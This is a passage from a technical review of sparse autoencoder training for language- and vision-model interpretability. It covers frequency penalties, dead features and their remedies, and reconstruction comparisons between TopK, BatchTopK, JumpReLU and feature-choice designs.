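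Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted the idea for Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a main penalty that pulls the number of active features towards a target and a second penalty on features that fire very often. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the second penalty prevented such features from forming.

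### The Hoyer density of a column

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, penalise each column according to how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the tokens. In their autoencoders, a feature's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the input, and the basic design has no step that sets activations to zero. Nearly every feature is therefore slightly active on nearly every token, so counting nonzero activations would be meaningless.

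Write $f_j$ for the column of feature $j$, which has one activation for each of $N$ tokens. Its Hoyer density is

$$H(f_j)=\frac{\lVert f_j\rVert_1/\lVert f_j\rVert_2-1}{\sqrt N-1}$$

The density is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. (The paper uses the number of features instead of $N$, but the density ranges from 0 to 1 only if $N$ is the length of the column.) Activations drawn from a normal distribution have a density of about 0.8. The training loss includes the sum of all features' densities, multiplied by a coefficient.

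Multiplying a whole column by 10 multiplies both norms by 10 and leaves the density unchanged. Shrinking a feature's activations therefore reduces the L1 penalty but not the Hoyer penalty. Dooms and Gauderis argue that this removes a cause of dead features. But the density is lowest for a feature that is active on only one token in the batch, so only the reconstruction error keeps a feature active on more than one token.

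If a feature is equally active on $n$ of the $N$ tokens in a batch and inactive on the rest, its density is $(\sqrt n-1)/(\sqrt N-1)$. In a batch of 1,536 tokens, that is 0.08 for 15 tokens, 0.30 for 154 and 0.70 for 768. The paper gives an upper limit of $n/N$, which is too low. For 154 tokens, that limit is 0.10, but the density is 0.30.

Because of the square root, each further token adds less to the Hoyer density than the last. Going from one active token to 15 adds about 11 times as much as going from 754 to 768. With the JumpReLU frequency penalty, by contrast, each further activation adds more than the last. Dividing a feature that is active on 40% of the batch into four equal parts would cut the frequency penalty by more than half, as calculated above, but would nearly double the total Hoyer density. The Hoyer penalty is therefore lower for a few widely active features than for many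 narrow ones that together fire on the same tokens.

### Are very frequent features artefacts?

Whether a designer should discourage very frequent features depends on what those features represent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted the features that fired on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders with 131,000 features, using about 10 million tokens. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more of these features than Gated autoencoders did, and the features tended to be less interpretable. But every autoencoder had fewer than 80 of them, less than 0.06% of its features.

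These features are more important than that percentage suggests. Seventy-eight features that each fire on at least 10% of tokens produce, on average, at least 7.8 activations per token. All of these autoencoders had fewer than 100 active features per token, so at least one in 13 of the active features on a typical token could be of this kind.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that features that fire very often reflect something real in the language model. Most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. A sparse autoencoder's activations are normally positive or zero, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is present on every token, one of the two features must fire on nearly every token.

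*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing each feature with every other one. For each pair, it multiplies the cosine similarity of the encoder weights by that of the decoder directions. A feature's score is its highest product, and most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Two nearly identical features would also score high, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues checked for such duplicates and found none.

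In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, they took the very frequent features of a trained autoencoder, removed the subspace spanned by those features' directions from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no very frequent features. Removing the subspace of an equally large set of less frequent features did not have this effect, and training for longer did not make very frequent features disappear. Very frequent features therefore seem to come from a particular part of the activation space, not from an accident of training.

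This doesn't show that the language model uses that part of the space, or that the individual features have a meaning. For that, the study examined what the features respond to and what happens when one changes them:

- Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some early-layer features distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- Near the end of the model, some promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. In layer 25, these made up 20% of the very frequent features.
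- Another 40% in that layer lie largely in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of them made the model more certain of its predictions, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the model's normalisation step. Others in this group had negligible effects.
- Some in the middle layers seem to stand for different topics in different texts.

For the last group, the researchers pushed the model's activations along a feature's direction and had another language model judge which topic the resulting text matched. The second model was unsure in 2–5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. A feature of this kind would score poorly on a standard interpretability test, which tries to find one explanation that fits many texts, even if the feature had a clear role in each text.

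The study explains less than half of the very frequent features. The researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### Stable subspaces, unstable features

The workshop paper also found that very frequent features span the same subspace in autoencoders trained from different random seeds, though the individual features differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Many of these fired more often than the features that all nine shared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which studies unstable features in general, also concludes that they span similar subspaces across seeds.

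A simple explanation is that sparsity can't identify features that are nearly always present. Suppose two quantities vary independently on every token. An autoencoder can represent them with a pair of opposed features for each quantity, or with both pairs rotated by 30 degrees within the same plane. Either way, two features are active on each token and the reconstruction is equally good, so the meaningful directions don't have a lower loss. The directions the autoencoder learns therefore depend on the random seed, even though the plane they lie in comes from the language model.

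This would reconcile much of the evidence on both sides. Individual features could be hard to interpret because each mixes several quantities, even though the quantities are real. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also mention this possibility.

A reader raised a similar objection in the discussion under *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the DeepMind report that introduced the frequency penalty. Very frequent features might be axes of a subspace that is always in use, or of a single multidimensional feature. Splitting them would then take the autoencoder further from the model's real structure, even if interpretability scores rose. The reader also asked why the spread of firing frequencies should matter, since the ordinary sparsity penalty at least relates to how briefly the activations can be described and the new term has no such justification.

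The DeepMind researchers agreed that something like this could be happening and said they offered the penalty as an idea, not as a proven improvement. They replied that a training method needs no principled justification as long as the evaluation measures what matters. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what matters. The possibility of splitting supports that doubt, since the weighted average doesn't measure whether four narrower features are closer to the model's structure than the one they replaced.

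### What this means for a cap on frequency

If very frequent features are mostly noisy mixtures, a cap on firing frequency does little harm and may force the autoencoder to learn the rarer features separately. The DeepMind penalty worsens reconstruction only slightly, which is compatible with this view. But the autoencoder could also be splitting the frequent features, which would preserve most of the reconstruction.

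A low cap is harmful if the features reflect quantities that are present on every token. If each feature has a quota of 8 tokens in a batch of 1,536, the autoencoder needs at least 192 features to represent one such quantity on every token, each covering a small part of the text. Otherwise, it has to leave the quantity out of the reconstruction.

Ayonrinde's Zipf quotas leave more room for very frequent features. In the earlier example with 24,576 features, the first 32 have quotas above 10% of the batch. The maximum quota $m_{\max}$ controls this, and setting it to 10% would rule out very frequent features much as the DeepMind penalty does, but without the exception for features that greatly reduce the error.

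Sun, Stolfo and colleagues criticise penalties of this kind and suggest giving an autoencoder separate capacity for subspaces that are always in use. A cap could then apply only to the remaining features. Rajamanoharan co-wrote both that paper and the DeepMind report, which had left open whether very frequent features should be removed.

Researchers could use Gemma Scope 2 to test the two views. They could train an autoencoder on the same activations without the frequency penalty, find the subspace spanned by its very frequent features, and check how well the penalised autoencoder reconstructs that subspace. Poor reconstruction would mean that the penalty had discarded the information, while good reconstruction by many moderately frequent features would suggest that it had split the very frequent ones.

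## Why features die and what each constraint does about it

A dead feature takes up parameters without contributing to any reconstruction. Simon and colleagues point out that if 70% of the features in a 32,000-feature dictionary are dead, the dictionary can represent at most 9,600 things. Each remaining feature may then have to combine several meanings, which is the problem the autoencoder was supposed to solve.

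### How a feature falls out of use

Under token choice, a feature can die in four steps:

1. The feature's score on a token is too low for the top $k$, so its activation is zero.
2. Its encoder weights and decoder direction get no gradient from that token and stay as they were.
3. The features that made the cut do get a gradient, and become better at reconstructing tokens of this kind.
4. When a similar token appears, the same features tend to win again.

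Ayonrinde describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which underused features become less useful and fire even less until they die. Rare features can get far less training than average. With 6,144 features, 32 of them active per token, and 10,000 training steps of 1,536 tokens, the average feature learns from 80,000 tokens, while a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 learns from about 150.

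Ayonrinde inferred the cycle from the distribution of firing frequencies. Simon and colleagues tracked dead features during training and found that the cycle can reverse. Many features that had never reached the top $k$ later did, because the activations of the features above them shrank. A dead feature can therefore start firing without any change to its own weights.

Mutual choice has the same cycle with a different cut-off. In the earlier example with three tokens and six features, feature C fires on token 3 under token choice with a score of only 1.2, because that token has just one stronger feature. Mutual choice removes this activation because its cut-off for the whole batch is above 3, but it lets C fire on token 1, where C's score of 7 was only the third highest. Features with low scores everywhere are therefore less likely to fire under mutual choice, while features that score high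 alongside stronger ones are more likely to. Features D, E and F get no gradient under either rule.

A positive quota breaks the cycle at the first step, because the feature no longer competes with other features. Feature F fires on token 3 with a score of 0.7 and gets a gradient. The quota doesn't help if it rounds down to zero or if all of the feature's scores are negative.

Even when a quota works, it guarantees only that F receives a gradient, which can kill a feature as well as revive it. If F's direction points away from the part of the input that the reconstruction misses, training lowers F's score on that token. If this happens often enough, all of F's scores could fall below zero, where ReLU blocks the gradient. But training also turns F's direction towards the missing part, which may rescue F before that happens. Simon and colleagues observed that training pushed the scores of some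 active features below zero in TopK autoencoders.

### Resampling and initialisation

The oldest remedy for dead features in language-model autoencoders is resampling, introduced by Bricken and colleagues. At intervals during training, it gives each dead feature new weights that point towards inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run in their ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which generally ended up with no more dead features than their TopK autoencoders. Resampling is still used with TopK, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*.

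Gao and colleagues use two other methods for TopK. One is to start each feature with its encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. If the two were independent random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, their inner product would typically be about 0.04 in magnitude, so the feature would hardly respond to an input exactly along its own decoder direction. With parallel weights, it responds most strongly to the inputs it can help reconstruct, so it is more likely to be selected on tokens where it is useful. Training can move the two apart afterwards. This initialisation also improved reconstruction substantially.

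### AuxK and aux_zipf_loss

The other method is AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active features miss. It computes

$$e = x-\hat{x},\qquad \hat{e}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the activations of the $k_{\text{aux}}$ highest-scoring dead features. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$. Gao and colleagues typically use $k_{\text{aux}}=512$ and $\alpha=1/32$. AuxK adds about 10% to the cost of training.

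Suppose the active features miss a component of size 1, and a dead feature's direction overlaps with it by 0.5. If the feature's activation is 0.2, the auxiliary loss (AuxK) raises the activation towards 0.5 and turns the feature's direction towards the missing component. The feature contributes nothing to the main reconstruction until it scores high enough to enter the top $k$ on some token. AuxK makes this more likely by training the feature on the main reconstruction's errors.

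In Gao and colleagues' tests, the number of dead features rose early in training and then generally fell when they used AuxK, the parallel initialisation or both. They attribute most of the improvement to using the two together.

AuxK does nothing for a feature that fires once in several million tokens, since such a feature is not dead. Ayonrinde suspects that many revived features are in this position, and therefore defines a wider class of dying features. A feature is dying if it meets two conditions:

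- It is among the 25% of features that fire least often.
- It fires less than 60% as often as the fitted Zipf curve predicts for its rank.

The additional loss, aux_zipf_loss, has the same form as AuxK but uses the highest-scoring dying features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux-zipf}}=\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2,\qquad \hat{e}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dying}}$$

This intervenes much earlier than AuxK. In a dictionary of 24,576 features with 32 active per token, the curve predicts that the feature at rank 20,000 fires on about one token in 5,100. It would count as dying if it fired on fewer than about one token in 8,500, even though at that rate it would still fire more than 1,000 times in 10 million tokens.

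The threshold has to come from the curve before rounding, because Algorithm 1 rounds every quota in the bottom quarter down to zero in this example. A threshold of 60% of the rounded quota would also be zero, and no feature can fire fewer than zero times, so the loss would never apply.

The definition also counts features as dying just because they are rare. Even at the lowest rank in this example, a feature counts as dying if it fires on fewer than one token in about 10,400. That would include features like the mostly interpretable ones that Bricken and colleagues found firing on around one token in 100,000. In a dictionary of this size, aux_zipf_loss would push such features to fire on the remaining reconstruction error, whether or not that error was related to their meaning.

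### How comparable are the reported rates?

The rates for very large dictionaries come from different language models and training methods:

| Autoencoder | Language model | Features | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK without remedies, Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2 million | up to 90% |
| TopK with AuxK and parallel initialisation, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% |
| ReLU, Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 64.7% |
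| Feature choice, Ayonrinde | not stated | 16 million and 34 million | 0% |

Ayonrinde cites 90% as the rate of dead features in an autoencoder with 16 million features and no remedies, and lists it under the standard ReLU design. But Gao and colleagues measured that rate in a TopK autoencoder with 2 million features, so their two results do not show that the remedies reduced the rate from 90% to 7% in the same autoencoder.

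The share of dead features might also have fallen below 7% with more training. Gao and colleagues did not have the resources to train their largest autoencoder until it stopped improving, and in their smaller tests the number of dead features fell during training. Still, 7% of 16 million features is about 1.1 million dead features.

The 64.7% figure is for an autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Gao and colleagues report that 12 million of its 34 million features were alive, which means 64.7% were dead. The decimal place probably comes from calculating with rounded numbers.

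Dead-feature rates also depend on how many tokens researchers check. Simon and colleagues evaluate on 100,000 held-out tokens, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 5,000. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 95% chance of counting as dead in a sample of 5,000, a 37% chance in 100,000, and almost no chance in 10 million.

The same threshold is stricter for wider dictionaries. With 32 active features per token, the average feature fires about 52,000 times in 10 million tokens if the dictionary has 6,144 features, but only about nine times if it has 34 million. A feature that fires a tenth as often as the average has a 39% chance of counting as dead in the larger dictionary and almost no chance in the smaller one.

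Ayonrinde also compares the designs at about 6,000 features, the only size for which the paper gives a dead-feature rate for every design. The standard ReLU design has 9.0% dead features, the version by Templeton and colleagues has 5.1%, and TopK and feature choice both have 0%.

The claims for larger dictionaries lack supporting detail. Ayonrinde describes experiments only on GPT-2 small, with at most 24,576 features. A dictionary of 34 million features is nearly 1,400 times as large. Ayonrinde doesn't give the language model, batch size or training length for the two largest dictionaries.

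The settings for the smaller runs would not work unchanged with 34 million features. Those runs used about 15 million tokens, so with 32 active features per token, the average feature would fire only about 14 times in the entire run. Keeping 0.8% of the features active, as in the smaller runs, would make dead features easy to avoid, but each token would then have 272,000 active features, too many for the autoencoder to be usefully sparse.

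A rate of 0% dead features also doesn't show what the quotas contribute. Ayonrinde lists feature choice as requiring no auxiliary losses, but the first training phase used both auxiliary losses and may have left few dead features for the quotas to revive. A direct test would take an autoencoder with many dead features and fine-tune one copy with quotas and one without, using no auxiliary loss in either.

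### Activation outliers

Simon and colleagues trained identical TopK autoencoders on different models and found almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. They attribute the dead features to some dimensions of the activation vector having large, nearly constant values on every token.

As described earlier, such outliers add a constant to each feature's score, which can keep the score negative on every token. TopK also eliminates most features with positive scores, because the few features most closely aligned with the average activation vector $\mu$ win every time. When $\mu$ is large relative to the variation around it, the share of features that never make the top $k$ at the start of training is approximately

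$$P \approx \Phi\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{F}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is again the ratio of the length of $\mu$ to the typical spread of the activations. With 64 of 8,192 features active and a sample of 100,000 tokens, $t_k$ is about 2.42 and $C$ about 4.26. For AlphaFold3, with a $\gamma$ of about 15, the formula gives 98%, which matches the measured rate before training. For a layer of ESM3 with a $\gamma$ of about 8, it gives 97%, while the reported rate for ESM3 is 83%. Simon and colleagues explain such overestimates by occasional extreme activations, which allow some features to fire after all.

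Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and this kind of feature death was 0.89. Experiments on artificial data, with $\gamma$ set directly, support a causal link.

Training can revive dead features, but slowly. In the artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, features that had positive scores but never made the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps. Features with only negative scores took much longer, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. Their own weights get no gradient, so they can revive only if the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the encoder subtracts from the input, moves towards $\mu$. With the bias frozen, these features never recovered.

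The bias learns slowly because the active features learn to reconstruct $\mu$ first, which removes most of the error that would otherwise move the bias. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, the bias had covered only 50–70% of the distance to $\mu$ after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

AuxK could not solve this, because it also applies a ReLU and gives no gradient to features with negative scores. But some active features also fell below zero and died as the winning features' activations shrank, and AuxK helped here by giving competing features with positive scores a gradient that kept more of them above zero. This made a large difference at a $\gamma$ of 10 to 20 but less at higher values, where most dead features had negative scores from the start.

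The remedy is to set $b_{\text{dec}}$ before training to the mean of the activation vectors, or to their geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. This centring removes the constant part of every score. On AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of dead features before training from 98% to under 5%. On the ESM3 layer, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring.

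Even with centring, about 58% of features were still dead after training on activations from Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. Four directions account for 99% of the variance in these 4,096-dimensional activations, so features aligned with them are selected over the others nearly every time. Whitening the activations, which rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, eliminated the remaining dead features.

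### Aligned training

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trace dead features to a different cause. Ordinary training lets a feature's encoder weights $w_i$ drift away from its decoder direction $d_i$. Their alignment score, the inner product $w_i\cdot d_i$, measures how well the two agree. In trained autoencoders of several designs, many features scored near 1, but a second group scored near zero.

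Their method forces every feature to have a score of exactly 1 throughout training. Instead of learning the encoder weights directly, the autoencoder learns a free vector $a_i$ and computes

$$w_i=a_i+\frac{1-a_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $d_i$ gives $a_i\cdot d_i+1-a_i\cdot d_i=1$, so, biases aside, a feature always responds to its own direction at the right strength. For example, if $d_i$ is $(1, 0)$ and $a_i$ is $(0.2, 0.5)$, the encoder weights are $(1, 0.5)$, and the input $3d_i$ gets a score of 3.

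Gao and colleagues' initialisation creates a similar link, but only at the start of training. Makhzani and Frey used the same vector for the encoder and decoder, which is stricter than aligned training. Brzozowski and Chung found that sharing the vector also reduced the number of dead features but made reconstruction worse.

Tests of aligned training used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, mostly with 50 million training tokens. With 4,096 features, about 20% were dead in standard ReLU autoencoders and almost none in aligned ones. The same effect was reported for TopK and BatchTopK with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, and in longer runs with 500 million tokens. Reconstruction also generally improved. Aligned training required no resampling, auxiliary loss or extra setting to tune.

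Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint prevents features from becoming inactive. Their results support this for the models they tested, but the constraint does not guarantee it. The encoder bias is still unconstrained, so a sufficiently negative bias could keep a feature's scores below zero on all real tokens. A feature could also point in a direction that the data never contain, or never score high enough to be in the top $k$.

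Aligned training doesn't remove the constant that outliers add to the scores either. A feature whose direction points away from $\mu$ can still have a large negative constant. Simon and colleagues found low $\gamma$ in other Pythia models, so the tests on Pythia-160M are probably weak evidence about models with severe outliers.

### What remains for quotas to solve

Quotas are unlikely to be the best remedy for outliers. By the formulas above, TopK would start with 98% of features dead on AlphaFold3. Feature choice with positive quotas would reduce this to about 40%, the share of features with only negative scores. Centring reduces it to under 5%, adds no computation after training starts, and works with any selection rule.

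Dead features may already be largely avoidable in autoencoders of ordinary dictionary size trained on language models. Simon and colleagues could train TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features, none of them dead, on every language model they tested. Their GPT-2 experiments used layer 6, as Ayonrinde's did, so one would expect a well-tuned TopK autoencoder to match feature choice's 0% rate of dead features on that layer.

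Very wide dictionaries leave more room for improvement. In the GPT-2 autoencoder with 2 million features, up to 90% of them dead, the activation budget allowed each feature to fire an average of 160 times in 10 million tokens. That was enough to keep every feature alive, but the selection distributed the activations too unevenly. Quotas address this problem. It is unclear whether aligned training would solve it, because it was tested only on dictionaries of up to about 65,000 features. However, feature choice at this size would need either enormous batches or quotas that apply over many batches.

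Quotas might also work on a model such as Evo1, because a feature outside the four dominant directions can still fire on the tokens where its own scores are highest, even though those scores are low compared with other features' scores. But the directions outside those four account for only 1% of the variance, so all such features together could improve the reconstruction very little. Whitening changes this by giving every direction equal weight in the reconstruction error.

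### Features that fire but add little

Preprocessing can reduce the number of dead features while making the features less useful. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues tried another common preprocessing step, which normalises each activation vector and rescales it. This reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to about 20%, almost as much as centring did. But the features captured fewer known biological concepts than those of the autoencoder trained on unprocessed activations.

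Centring improved both measures. With 2,048 features, the autoencoder captured 100 of 187 biological concepts with centring and 61 without it. An uncentred autoencoder with 8,192 features captured only 73. If about 75% of those 8,192 features were dead, as in the main experiment on this layer, the larger autoencoder had about as many live features as the smaller centred one. In that case, centring must have improved individual features as well as increasing the number of live ones.

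Alignment is only a weak sign of usefulness. In ordinary autoencoders, Brzozowski and Chung found a correlation of 0.32 between a feature's alignment score and how well a language model could explain the feature, so alignment accounts for about a tenth of the variation in explanation quality. Aligned training gives every feature a score of 1, so we can no longer use the score to tell good features from bad ones.

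They also tested usefulness by training a classifier, for example to predict people's professions, on data where profession correlated with gender. They then removed the features that represented gender and measured how much the classifier improved on balanced data. On Pythia-160M, aligned autoencoders did better at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, standard autoencoders did slightly better with up to about 110 active features per token, and aligned ones did better above that.

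This distinction matters especially for feature choice, because a quota can make a feature fire on irrelevant tokens. The dead-feature rate doesn't reveal such activations, but the reconstruction error can. A researcher can use the formula given earlier to calculate how much removing a feature would raise the squared error on each token where it fires. If the average change is zero or negative, the feature is alive but does not help the reconstruction. Ayonrinde doesn't report this measure, which would show how many of the features that quotas keep active do help.

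## Reconstruction quality at equal average sparsity

On language models, BatchTopK usually reconstructs activations better than TopK at the same average number of active features. The evidence that quotas help is much weaker, because the only test on a language model changed several things at once.

### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing two autoencoders isolates the effect of a selection rule only if they share everything else: the language model, the layer, the number of features, the training text, the number of training tokens and the average L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs this way and kept the training data in the same order.

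Brzozowski and Chung improved the reconstructions of TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders just by aligning each feature's encoder weights with its decoder direction. If researchers introduced a new selection rule together with a change like this, they couldn't tell which had improved reconstruction.

The L0 that counts is the measured one, which can differ from the designer's setting:

- In a TopK autoencoder that Yao and colleagues trained with $k = 640$, many texts activated fewer than 640 features, presumably because too few scores were positive.
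- BatchTopK meets its average exactly in training but only approximately once a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection.
- JumpReLU reaches a given L0 only by trial and error. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the original JumpReLU paper compared autoencoders with significantly different sparsity.
- Feature choice with Zipf quotas loses activations to rounding and to the cap on very frequent features. With 24,576 features, a nominal 197 per token and a cap equal to the batch size, Algorithm 1 would leave about 176.

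Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, to check that one design's lead is not just noise.

### BatchTopK against TopK

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on a billion tokens of web text, using layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had lower normalised MSE than TopK on both models and raised the language model's cross-entropy less. On GPT-2 small they also varied the dictionary size from 3,072 to 24,576 features at $k = 32$, and BatchTopK was better in most comparisons.

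Karvonen and colleagues found the same order for autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features and 500 million training tokens. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders, with ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well, but ReLU was still worse.

The gain must come from ordinary tokens, because Karvonen and colleagues left the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token out of the evaluation and it made up at most about 0.1% of their training data.

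### Where the gain comes from

As with the cut-offs derived earlier, the analysis by Lubana and colleagues gives TopK one Lagrange multiplier for each token and BatchTopK one for the whole batch. Each multiplier measures how much one more activation would reduce the error. When the multipliers differ between tokens, moving an activation from a token where it reduces the error less to one where it reduces the error more lowers the total error.

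In the earlier table with three tokens and six features, token choice keeps the 1.2 on token 3 but discards the 7 on token 1. If the feature directions are at right angles and the scores are correct, swapping the two would reduce the squared error by $7^2 - 1.2^2 = 47.6$, or 16% of the total squared activation. The swap gives the mask that mutual choice selects.

A simple model shows how large the gain could be over many tokens. Suppose each additional feature multiplies the squared error on token $i$ by the same factor $r < 1$, so that the error with $k_i$ features is $A_i r^{k_i}$. Giving every token $k$ features results in an average error of

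$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} A_i\, r^{k}$$

With the same total budget, the best allocation gives harder tokens more features until all tokens have the same error, which is

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{B} A_i\Big)^{1/B} r^{k}$$

The improvement is the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means of the $A_i$. If half the tokens are twice as hard as the rest, a flexible budget reduces the error by 6%, and if they are four times as hard, by 20%. If all tokens are equally hard, it does not reduce the error.

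In this model, the percentage reduction in error doesn't depend on $k$, but the absolute reduction shrinks as the error does. This may partly explain why the designs were so close above an L0 of 100. BatchTopK will probably gain less than the model predicts, because it ranks activations by size, not by how much they reduce the error.

### A vision model where the two rules tie

In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules on DINOv3-B, a vision model that represents each small patch of an image as a vector. They tested several autoencoder designs before choosing one for selecting training images. They gave each autoencoder 16,384 features and trained it on 100 million patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

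| Design | Average L0 | Normalised MSE | Dead features | KL divergence | Accuracy drop | CKNNA | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=16$ | 16.00 | 0.32 | 529 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BatchTopK, $k=16$ | 16.04 | 0.32 | 230 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| TopK, $k=32$ | 32.00 | 0.26 | 472 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| BatchTopK, $k=32$ | 32.12 | 0.26 | 191 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

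Normalised MSE and cosine similarity compare the reconstruction with the original vector, but cosine similarity compares only their directions. The KL divergence and the accuracy drop measure the effect on the vision model's output. To calculate them, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations with reconstructions, ran the rest of the network and used a fixed classifier to label the images. The KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities changed. The accuracy drop is the fall in the share of correct labels, so a drop of 0.09 means nine percentage points.

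CKNNA is high when inputs that are close together in the original activations are also close together in the feature activations. The count of dead features includes those that fire less often than a small threshold.

BatchTopK had fewer than half as many dead features, but this did not improve reconstruction. The normalised MSE was the same to two decimal places, although rounding could hide a difference of up to about 3–4%. BatchTopK's KL divergence was slightly worse. BatchTopK had the better CKNNA at $k = 16$, and TopK had the better CKNNA at $k = 32$. This reversal looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the rule.

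A possible explanation is that image patches differ less in difficulty than words do. Another is that Zhang and colleagues trained their TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with a Matryoshka objective, which requires the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group, and so on for ten nested groups. Training minimizes the average error over all ten groups, while the table reports the error of the full reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues also found that, at low L0, Matryoshka BatchTopK recovered less loss than ordinary BatchTopK. The tie is therefore compatible with the results on language models, but it suggests that the advantage of a flexible budget may not carry over to other data or training objectives.

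Zhang and colleagues also trained two ReLU autoencoders, which averaged 6.75 and 151 active features. The second had an MSE of 0.22, lower than that of any autoencoder in the table, but it used almost five times as many features as the designs with $k = 32$, so its lower MSE doesn't show which design is better.

### BatchTopK against JumpReLU

JumpReLU also lets the number of features vary between tokens, so comparing it with BatchTopK mainly tests whether separate thresholds for each feature help. On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and did less damage to the language model's predictions at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower reconstruction error at every $k$, but it did less damage to predictions only at $k = 16$, while JumpReLU did less at 32 and 64.

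The two measures can disagree because the MSE doesn't measure how much each error affects predictions. JumpReLU may do better on predictions by giving weak but important features a low threshold.

A related hypothesis, from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), is that each JumpReLU threshold adjusts to roughly the right cut-off for its feature, which BatchTopK's single threshold can't do. In the paper's experiments, JumpReLU seemed to handle a high L0 better than BatchTopK, and its thresholds varied more between features as L0 rose. The hypothesis would fit the results on Gemma, where JumpReLU was ahead at the higher values of $k$, but the same pattern did not appear on GPT-2 small.

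JumpReLU's lead over BatchTopK did not appear in the larger benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues either. On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, their JumpReLU autoencoders recovered less loss than both BatchTopK and TopK below an L0 of 100. Their dictionaries were four times as large as those of Bussmann and colleagues, they trained on different text with half as many tokens, and they ignored the BOS token in evaluation. Any of these differences, or a better choice of JumpReLU settings in one of the studies, could have changed the order. BatchTopK beat TopK in both studies, but it remains unclear whether it beats JumpReLU.

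### Ayonrinde's test of feature choice

Ayonrinde compared Mutual Choice, Feature Choice, TopK and ReLU autoencoders on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries had 3,072 to 24,576 features, with an average of 0.8% active per token. Each run used batches of 1,536 tokens and lasted 10,000 steps or until the autoencoder stopped improving. Mutual Choice and Feature Choice scored better than TopK on loss recovered at equivalent sparsity. Ayonrinde shows this in a graph but does not state the size of the gap.

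The Mutual Choice result agrees with the larger studies of BatchTopK, although the auxiliary loss for dying features may have contributed to the gain. The Feature Choice result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning with quotas was added after the Mutual Choice phase and may have given those autoencoders up to twice as much training as the TopK ones.

The extra training could matter because each run covered at most about 15 million tokens, compared with a billion in the experiments by Bussmann and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU autoencoders at several points in training and found that many measures had reached most of their final level by 50 million tokens, then kept improving slowly. An autoencoder trained on only 15 million tokens might therefore improve with another 15 million under any selection rule.

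Ayonrinde tuned the learning rates but didn't search extensively over settings, so some designs may have had better settings than others. The largest runs included two further auxiliary losses, which penalize decoder directions for pointing the same way. Ayonrinde doesn't say whether the TopK autoencoders had them.

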